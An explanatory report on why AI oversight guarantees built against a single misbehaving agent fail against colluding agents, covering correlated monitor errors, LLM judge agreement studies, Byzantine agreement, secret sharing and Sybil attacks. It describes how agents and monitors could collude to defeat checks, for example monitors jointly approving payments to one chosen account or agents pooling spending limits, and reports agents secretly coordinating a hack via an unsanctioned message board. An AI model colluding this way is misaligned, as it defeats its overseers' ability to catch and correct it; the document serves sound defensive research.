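# Oversight guarantees that hold against one adversary but fail against colluding agents

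## What an oversight guarantee assumes about the adversary

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, so it can carry out tasks with little supervision. Oversight means checking what agents do, and stopping or correcting them when they go wrong. An oversight guarantee is a claim that a bad outcome is impossible, or at least rare, for every adversary in a stated class. An adversary is the agent or group of agents that misbehaves, and the class specifies how many agents an adversary may contain and what they can do.

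Many oversight guarantees assume that one agent misbehaves while everything around it works as intended. That assumption is becoming harder to defend because companies now run many agents, often copies of one model, that interact in shared codebases and markets. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people.

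Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raised the concern early, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They wrote that the vast majority of AI safety research had studied a single AI system, yet many of the more promising safety schemes use several, for example one to do the work and another to check it. These schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, so collusion undermines them immediately. Very few studies had tested how well the schemes withstand collusion. The report also records an opposing view from the researcher Eric Drexler, that developers can readily prevent collusion by restricting agents' communication channels, training data and objectives.

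### Agents, instances and monitors

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and each running copy is an instance. A developer pays for training once and can then run the same weights as millions of instances, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a basic fact about software-based AI. These instances differ only in their instructions, tools and the text they have read so far. Ten agents may therefore be ten different models or ten instances of one model.

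A monitor is a model, program or person that judges an agent's action or output. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses the example of an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Before a payment goes out, monitors compare it with the firm's records and approve or block it. A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad actions it approves, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good actions it blocks.

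A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate both matter because bad actions are usually scarce. Suppose agents propose 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the monitor misses 20% of the fraudulent payments and flags 1% of the honest ones. It catches 80 frauds and lets 20 through. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest payments, so more than half of its alarms are false. A stricter setting would catch more fraud but also block more honest payments, which would make the system less useful and take up more of the reviewers' time.

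### The parts of a guarantee

High-risk industries already have a format for claims of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the format to advanced AI. Their developer describes the whole "macrosystem" of models, other software and people, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies the assumptions about the setting. The developer then argues that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period lies below a threshold, for example 0.1%. For oversight, it helps to sort these elements into four parts:

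- the system, meaning all the agents, monitors, software and people that the claim covers;
- the trusted components, which the claim assumes will work as intended;
- the adversary class, meaning the sets of parties that may misbehave, together with their powers;
- the bad outcome, with the probability that the claim permits.

The word "adversary" comes from cryptography, where it means a hypothetical party that tries to defeat a system. A designer can plan for an adversarial agent without believing that the agent is hostile. The designer assumes the worst so that safety does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. A guarantee needs to specify what adversaries can do as carefully as how many there are. An adversary may follow the rules while gathering information, or it may break them. It may fix its plan in advance or adapt to what it observes.

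The claim "the monitor misses 1% of bad actions" is not a guarantee unless it specifies whether the bad actions are accidents or come from an agent that knows how the monitor works. A guarantee may also trust the wrong components. If the monitor runs on the same weights as the agent it checks, a designer who distrusts the agent has little reason to trust the monitor and should include it in the adversary class.

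The permitted probability also applies to the whole system, not to each agent. If each of *n* agents independently causes the bad outcome with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand agents and a probability of 0.01% each, that chance is about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues give this formula as a naive model but reject it, in part because developers who catch one agent trying to cause harm can shut down or restrict the rest.

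That correction adds an assumption about timing. Suppose any attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of discovery, and that the developer shuts everything down at the first discovery. If agents act one after another, the total risk stays at 10%, because the first attempt either succeeds or triggers the shutdown. If ten agents make independent attempts at the same moment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, because the shutdown comes too late to stop the others. A guarantee that depends on learning from the first failure therefore implicitly excludes simultaneous attempts from its adversary class.

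### One adversary or a coalition

A coalition is a subset of agents that collude. Let a system contain *n* agents, and let *ε* be the permitted probability of the bad outcome. Two claims can then sound alike:

- For every single agent, if that agent misbehaves in any way while the others behave as intended, the bad outcome has probability at most *ε*.
- For every coalition of up to *k* agents, if its members misbehave in any way, including by a joint plan, the bad outcome has probability at most *ε*.

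The claims are the same when *k* is 1. For larger *k*, the coalition claim implies the single-agent claim, but not the reverse. One reason is that the coalition claim covers more cases. Ten agents can form 175 different groups of up to three, and only ten of those are single agents. The more important reason is that a group has options that none of its members has alone.

Suppose a firm runs ten purchasing agents and allows each to spend $1,000 a day. Trusted payment software rejects any purchase that would take an agent over its limit. This guarantees that a single misbehaving agent can cost the firm at most $1,000 a day. But if all ten agents collude and each sends $1,000 to the same worthless supplier, the firm loses $10,000 in a day, even though every agent has stayed within its limit and the software has worked correctly.

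This fits the definition of agent collusion in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), in which agents coordinate to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them individually. A coalition of *k* agents can spend up to *k* times $1,000, so how many colluding agents the guarantee covers depends on how large a loss the firm counts as a bad outcome. If it can absorb a loss of $5,000, the individual limits protect it against any five agents but not against six. If agents can also start new agents, each with a fresh allowance, the limits do not cap the loss.

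The firm could instead have the software cap total spending across all ten accounts at $5,000. This limit holds against every coalition, since it doesn't matter which agent spends the money. But the software then needs access to every account, and honest agents will sometimes be unable to spend because other agents have used up the day's budget.

In some systems, the danger appears only when particular agents interact. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove this with a small construction. They define a family of senders and a family of receivers, and give each member its own number. A sender only passes on its number. A receiver runs a dangerous program if its own number arrives, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, whatever input it gets. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, but pairing it with receiver 1 triggers the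 dangerous program.

The same construction rules out any list of approved agents that would determine whether every pair is safe. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both members were on such a list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 form a safe pair, so both are on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 also form a safe pair, so they are on it too. Sender 1 and receiver 1 are then both on the list but unsafe together, which is a contradiction.

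Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches a similar result by looking at capabilities. If a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and two agents hold one each, neither can reach the goal alone but the pair can. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include some minimal unsafe set. Spera grants that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have long known about the phenomenon. Spera, who has a provisional patent on methods from the paper, also examined 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities together. The figure suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but it does not measure how often they lead to harm.

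These proofs use artificial agents and show only that tests of individual agents cannot rule out a dangerous group. They do not show that most groups of safe agents are dangerous. They also do not rule out overseeing a group in principle, since Franco and Gershenson point out that an observer who sees everything can treat the group as one larger agent. A monitor assigned to one agent lacks that view, however good its judgement, and agents that belong to different companies may have no common monitor. Examining a whole group can also require a great deal of computation, because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

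Research on controlling untrusted models has mostly assumed a single untrusted model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* now invites proposals to extend this work to groups of models. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that tests in 2026 found that monitors that check one instance at a time are weaker against coordinated instances.

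Guarantees that rest on incentives can have the same gap. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose two agents each earn 2 points when both work honestly. If only one cheats, its honest partner reports it, so the cheater earns 0 and the partner still earns 2. If both cheat, neither reports the other and each earns 3. Honest work by both is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that cheats alone drops from 2 to 0, but both agents gain if they switch to cheating together. Joint cheating is also an equilibrium because an agent that returns to honest work alone drops from 3 to 2, so neither needs a promise from the other to keep cheating.

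### Collusion and sanctioned cooperation

Agents that work together are often doing what their operator wants. Collusion is coordination among agents toward an outcome that their overseer did not authorize and would reject. Both conditions are necessary, so two agents that find an unplanned shortcut the overseer would welcome have not colluded.

A firm might assign one agent to write code and another to review it. If the two discuss a bug in a shared file, the firm benefits. If the reviewer approves the writer's faulty code because the writer approves the reviewer's faulty code in return, they are colluding, though they use the same file and perhaps equally polite messages. The two exchanges differ in whether they serve the firm's purpose for the review. A monitor that measures only how much agents communicate will therefore confuse teamwork with collusion, and a ban on all contact would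 remove much of the reason for using several agents.

In law and economics, collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a rule. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it can be hard to attribute an intention to simple systems such as trading algorithms. The definition used here doesn't require secrecy either. In 2026, OpenAI agents did cooperate secretly, using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines this case.

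### Communication, silent coordination and joint failure

Several agents can produce a bad outcome together in three ways, and each has a familiar parallel in human markets.

Agents may communicate openly or through a covert channel, which is a way of passing information that the system's designer did not intend. Competing companies that fix prices often agree in secret too. The FTC, a US competition regulator, notes that circumstantial evidence can still expose them, such as identical contract terms with no legitimate business explanation.

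Agents may also coordinate without messages, when each acts on what it expects the others to do. The FTC (1999) described the equivalent among firms in a market with few sellers, where a seller who expects rivals to match any price cut has little to gain from making one. If all the sellers reason this way, vigorous price competition disappears without any illegal agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction may not hold for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very unlike human speech.

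Finally, agents may merely have correlated failures, in which several components fail on the same case more often than independence predicts, with or without intent. Another FTC publication explains that wheat farmers' prices rise and fall together because a drought reduces the supply for all of them. The farmers have not agreed on anything or anticipated one another's responses. Similarly, three monitors that check a payment against the same false e-mail can all approve it. Zanolini counts them as one monitor. The ten purchasing agents would also lose $10,000 if they all misread the same price list.

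The remedy depends on the cause. Cutting off messages may stop agents that rely on them, but it doesn't prevent silent coordination or correct a false document that every monitor reads. Matching decisions alone also don't show that agents are working together, since a shared cause can produce them too. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming, but thinks AI companies and outside evaluators still underestimate them.

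A worst-case guarantee can cover all three if its adversary class includes the right groups. Zanolini represents colluding monitors as a group that may fail together, whatever the reason. It is hard to know which groups to include. Established methods for combining several monitors' judgements, such as averaging their scores, are defined without specifying which joint failures they tolerate.

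## Why several checkers can miss the same thing

People usually respond to an unreliable monitor by adding more monitors. How much this helps depends on how often the monitors miss the same bad actions, which their individual miss rates do not measure.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose three monitors check every action, any one of them can block it, and each misses 10% of bad actions. A bad action gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

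Now suppose 2% of bad actions have a feature that fools all three monitors, such as a forged document that all of them read. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so a test of any single monitor gives the same result as before. Let *q* be a monitor's miss rate on the other 98% of bad actions. Then:

0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, so *q* = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8.16%

If the monitors' misses are independent on those other cases, all three miss one of them with probability *q*³, or about 0.054%. The joint miss rate is therefore:

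0.02 + 0.98*q*³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%

That is about 20 times the rate for independent monitors. Further monitors shrink only the second term, so the total never falls below 2%.

| Monitors | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0004% |

Adding monitors also increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, independently of the others, three monitors together block about 3% and ten block almost 10%.

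Researchers often summarise shared errors as a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for monitors that always err on the same cases. For two of the monitors above, the correlation is (0.0265 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.18. Even when the correlation looks small, three monitors can together miss twenty times as much as they would if their errors were independent.

### Programs that fail together

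Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. They predicted the gain in reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and required each version to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million further tests and compared the results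 with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults appeared in versions from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug. They thought one possible explanation was that some parts of any problem are harder than others. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not reject N-version programming altogether. Some of its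 proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

A mathematical model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, shows how independent work can produce dependent failures. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is E[*θ*²], whereas independence predicts (E[*θ*])². The difference between them is the variance of *θ*:

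E[*θ*²] − (E[*θ*])² = Var(*θ*)

Even if two checkers don't affect each other, the chance that both miss a problem is higher than the product of their separate miss rates unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

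The monitors with the shared cause fit this model, with *θ* equal to 1 on 2% of bad actions and 0.0816 on the rest. Two of these monitors both miss 2.65% of bad actions, compared with the 1% that independence predicts. The difference is the variance of *θ*, about 0.0165.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they worked through assumed distributions. In one, a program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes 17 versions. On an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

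Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same test case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

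Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and it takes little effort now that agents write the programs. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once in the million cases.

### How language models share errors

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A standard correction compares the excess over chance with the largest excess possible:

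(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of cases, the result is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

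A simpler approach is to count how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

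Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the remaining models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this stricter baseline predicts.

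Models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are both highly capable, but which factor matters more differs between the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher with a shared developer, about 8 points higher with a shared architecture, and about 5 points higher with the same difference in accuracy.

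Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unknown.

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 other models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues explain that when a judge and the model it grades believe the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. A monitor that shares an agent's blind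 spots is therefore most lenient on the errors those blind spots cause.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, two judges with this correlation would both be wrong on almost 5% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Errors were less correlated, at 0.20, among five small open-weight models that were right only about two thirds of the time.

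Benchmarks contain wrong labels, and good judges will all be marked wrong on those questions, which can inflate the correlation between their errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with an apparent error rate of 8% would show a correlation of nearly 0.5 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely moved the correlation among their open-weight judges. That result may not hold for frontier models, which are far more accurate, so 0.56 may overstate how many real mistakes they share. These studies also measure ordinary mistakes on test questions, and monitors that look for harmful actions may share more or fewer errors.

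### What different model families add

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it checks, ideally from a different family (a group of related models, usually from one developer), though he says using a different family is more unusual in practice. There is a good case for at least not using a copy of the agent as its monitor. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

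The further gain from a different family is less certain. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. At these correlations, two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions would jointly miss 5.8% if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they did not. The reduction is worthwhile, but 4.1% is still about four times the 1% that independent monitors would jointly miss.

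Some studies find no such difference. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

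Correlation also limits what a large panel can add. Statisticians convert *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones with this formula, where *ρ* is the average correlation:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes on similar tasks.

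The formula describes how much independent information a panel contains and does not directly predict its accuracy. But Kohli's panel was hardly more accurate than its best member, at 72.0% against 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item in 1,000. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent voters. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about items like these and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

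Combining strong and weak models can add more independence than combining models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. At that correlation, a frontier judge with an 8% error rate and an open-weight judge with a 34% error rate would both be wrong on about 3.6% of cases. Two frontier judges, each with an 8% error rate and with a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on 4.8%. But the mixed pair would also disagree on about 35% of cases, against 6% for the frontier pair, and somebody would have to resolve those disagreements.

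It may be possible to choose monitors by measured differences instead of company names. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, because texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together. They then corrected for how often each character appeared. Corrected shared failure on ten unrelated benchmarks was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure in this way. They did not test whether a panel chosen by this method performs better.

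Using different working methods can also help, though modestly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two attempts were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time if they used the same formal language and 22% if they used different ones. On a second benchmark, the figure fell from 10% to 6%.

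Checkers from different model families may still miss the same thing for two reasons. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and get similar further training, which could give them common misconceptions, although no study here isolates that effect. They may also rely on the same evidence. In Zanolini's attacks on payment monitors, a forged record could fool models of every family that relied on it. Anderson adds that a shared codebase or a popular website could cause many agents to misbehave at once. Using a different model family does not correct a false document, so monitors also need separate sources of evidence.

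### When a coalition chooses the failures

Most of these measurements use cases from a benchmark or a random generator, not cases chosen to make the models fail. An agent that wants a bad action approved has no reason to pick cases at random. If it finds an input that fools every monitor, it can use that input each time. The shared cause in the earlier example affects 2% of an ordinary sample of bad actions, but it could affect every bad action by an agent that has discovered it.

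Colluding monitors can create a common weakness if they don't already have one. Suppose three monitors catch every bad payment except those to one account, which all three approve. If such payments make up one in 10,000 of the bad payments in a test, the measured joint miss rate is 0.01%. By this measure, the panel looks ten times safer than three independent monitors that each miss 10%, which would have a joint miss rate of 0.1%. But if the agent that proposes payments is also colluding, it can send money to that account at any time, and all three monitors will approve it.

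In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the joint failure rate depends on how likely checkers are to fail on each input (*θ*) and how often each input occurs. When failures are accidental, neither factor responds to the designer's safeguards. But if the agent and its monitors collude, they control both. The monitors choose which inputs to fail on, and the agent supplies those inputs.

A low measured correlation therefore gives no protection against collusion. If the test contains no payment to the chosen account, the colluding monitors make no errors, so there are none to correlate. The average correlation can also mislead when no judge is colluding. Hossain and colleagues altered a test so that a growing share of cases exploited the tendency of half their judges to favour a response for its position. The majority vote became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to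 0.07. By the formula above, the panel seemed to grow from 3.4 effective votes to 6.0.

Adding a fourth monitor reduces accidental misses if its mistakes differ from those of the other three, but it helps against collusion only if it doesn't collude too. When two of three monitors collude, the system misses the cases they choose as often as the third monitor does, which is 10% of the time on average and more if the colluders can predict what it will miss. A monitor from another model family may be less likely to collude with the agent, but studies of correlated errors don't measure how likely models are to collude.

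## Approval rules that tolerate a limited number of failures

Some oversight guarantees hold as long as the number of misbehaving parties stays within a limit set in advance. Those parties may do anything, including follow a joint plan, so the guarantees cover lone adversaries and coalitions up to the limit, but not larger coalitions. Most of these guarantees come from cryptography and from distributed computing, the study of how separate computers can work together when some fail.

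### Generals and traitors

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described computers as generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. Some generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander, and a traitor can send any message to anyone. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
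- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending each a different order.

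Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values he holds. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack, Lieutenant 1 holds "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and whatever Lieutenant 3 claims. Lieutenant 1 therefore attacks, and so does Lieutenant 2. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants pass on his messages honestly, so they hold the same three values and make the same decision.

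The method fails if Lieutenants 2 and 3 are both traitors. The loyal commander orders an attack, both traitors report "retreat", and Lieutenant 1 receives one "attack" and two "retreats". He retreats, leaving the commander to attack alone. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with ordinary messages, any method needs at least 3*f* + 1 generals to cope with *f* traitors, so it takes four generals to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

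Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is a traitor. Loyal generals then reach agreement no matter how many traitors there are, even if the traitors forge one another's signatures. But they may agree on a bad order. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" points out that a faulty sensor can supply meaningless data, and that its method only ensures that every working processor uses the same data. For AI agents, such a protocol can make ten copies of a ledger record the same payment, but it does not check whether the firm owed the money.

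### Secrets and calculations that no small group controls

A firm can also divide a power among several parties so that a small group cannot use it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret, such as the key that signs a company's cheques, into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

For *k* = 2, the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is 7 + 3*x*, calculated with arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock wraps around at 12. The pieces for *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. Any two pieces determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. Someone who holds only the first piece knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so all eleven remain equally likely.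 For *k* = 3, the method uses a parabola instead.

In Shamir's example, each executive of a company carries a card with one piece of the key, and the signing device needs any three cards to sign a cheque. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge one. Two colluders can learn nothing about the key from their pieces, but adding a third piece reveals the whole key.

The threshold also determines how many holders it takes to block a signature. With five cards and a threshold of three, any three executives can block a signature by staying away. If the firm raises the threshold to five, no group of four can forge a cheque, but any one executive can stop the firm from paying its bills. Approval by several monitors involves the same trade-off.

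Secure multi-party computation extends the idea from keeping secrets to calculating with them. Several parties compute a result from their private data, and each learns only the result and what it can deduce from that result and its own data. With private channels between every pair, these protocols can tolerate any coalition of fewer than a third of the parties without relying on encryption. If the parties can also broadcast messages that are guaranteed to be the same for every recipient, the limit rises to just under half, a condition known as an honest majority. Other protocols offer a weaker guarantee against a dishonest majority. The colluders can stop the calculation, but they cannot make honest parties accept a wrong result or reveal their data.

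Even a perfect protocol of this kind can protect someone against one curious party but fail against two. Suppose three employees compute the total of their salaries. An employee who subtracts her own salary learns only the sum of the other two. If two employees share their salaries with each other, they can subtract both from the total and learn the third exactly. The protocol's guarantee still holds, because the colluders used only the result and their own data. The leak comes from the firm's choice of calculation, whose result reveals more to a coalition than to a single person.

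### When a count misleads

All these thresholds apply to parties, but a system can usually identify parties only by names, accounts or keys. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, a real participant, from an identity, the way that participant appears to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. If a system tolerates a share *φ* of faulty identities and each faulty entity can present *g* of them, it tolerates only a share *φ*/*g* of faulty entities. A system built to survive the failure of a third of its members would survive the failure of only one in 30 if each attacker could pose as ten members.

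One defence is to make each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur shows that this achieves little, because an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ten identities. If the system tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can reuse the same computer for every test and create as many identities as it likes.

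If a system admits a newcomer once *q* members vouch for it, *q* colluding members can admit any number of false identities. Members across the whole system must also test newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, with 100 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, a single weak attacker could apply to ten groups of ten members in turn and gain ten identities. Douceur concludes that a large system needs a trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different entity.

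Such an authority can stop an outsider from posing as many agents, but ten certified agents may still be instances of one model. Whether they count as one party or ten depends on which failures the guarantee is meant to tolerate. A server crash may take down one instance and leave the other nine running, but all ten may fail together if the model has a flaw or its instances are disposed to collude with one another.

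He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, apply this to AI agents that vote on changes to a computer system. In their example, the proposed change would give a service account write access where it could previously only read. Each agent identifies itself correctly, reads the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs its vote. Enough of them vote to approve the change, even though it breaks a rule about who may control what. The classical guarantee allows for *f* faulty members but assumes that everyone else judges correctly, and these agents misjudged the change while following the protocol.

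Suppose ten voters decide whether to approve each change. The classical limit allows three of them to be faulty, since 10 = 3 × 3 + 1, and a common rule then requires seven approvals. Three saboteurs cannot pass a bad change alone under this rule. But if five of the other voters share a model that misreads the request, the bad change gets eight approvals, even though there are still only three saboteurs. Requiring nine approvals would stop it, but the saboteurs could then block every good change by withholding their votes, since only seven other voters remain. No threshold prevents both problems, because any threshold high enough to stop the bad change also lets the saboteurs block good ones.

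He and Yu therefore add a second limit, on how many rule-abiding voters may approve the same bad action, and outline how to estimate it from test data. Their second paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), compares the problem to data centres, where engineers track which machines share a rack or power supply because the number of copies does not show how many could fail at once. It recommends counting paths that do not share a fault instead of counting agent instances.

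### Listing the groups that may fail together

A designer can list the groups of components that may fail together instead of limiting the number of failures. *Do we have a quorum?*, a set of lecture notes that draws on work by Malkhi and Reiter from 1998, calls such a list a fail-prone system. No group on the list contains another, and the designer assumes that on any occasion some listed group includes every faulty component. A limit of *f* failures is the special case in which the designer lists every group of *f* components.

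Zanolini applies this theory to monitors that approve or reject an agent's actions. A rule for combining their verdicts is safe if no bad action ever gets through, and live if every good action does. Three further terms describe when a rule can be both:

- The cover number is the smallest number of listed groups that together include every monitor.
- A kernel is a set of monitors that does not fit inside any listed group, so at least one of its members must be right.
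- The kernel rule executes an action once the monitors that approve it form a kernel.

A designer has three monitors. A1 and A2 are instances of one model, and B is an instance of another. The designer lists two groups, {A1, A2} and {B}. A kernel must include B and at least one of A1 and A2, so the kernel rule requires approval from both models. This rule is safe, but the two listed groups together include all three monitors, so the cover number is 2. The rule blocks a good action if B wrongly rejects it.

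No other rule would do better. Suppose A1 and A2 approve an action and B rejects it. Either the action is good and B is wrong, or it is bad and both instances of A are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule will either execute some bad actions or block some good ones.

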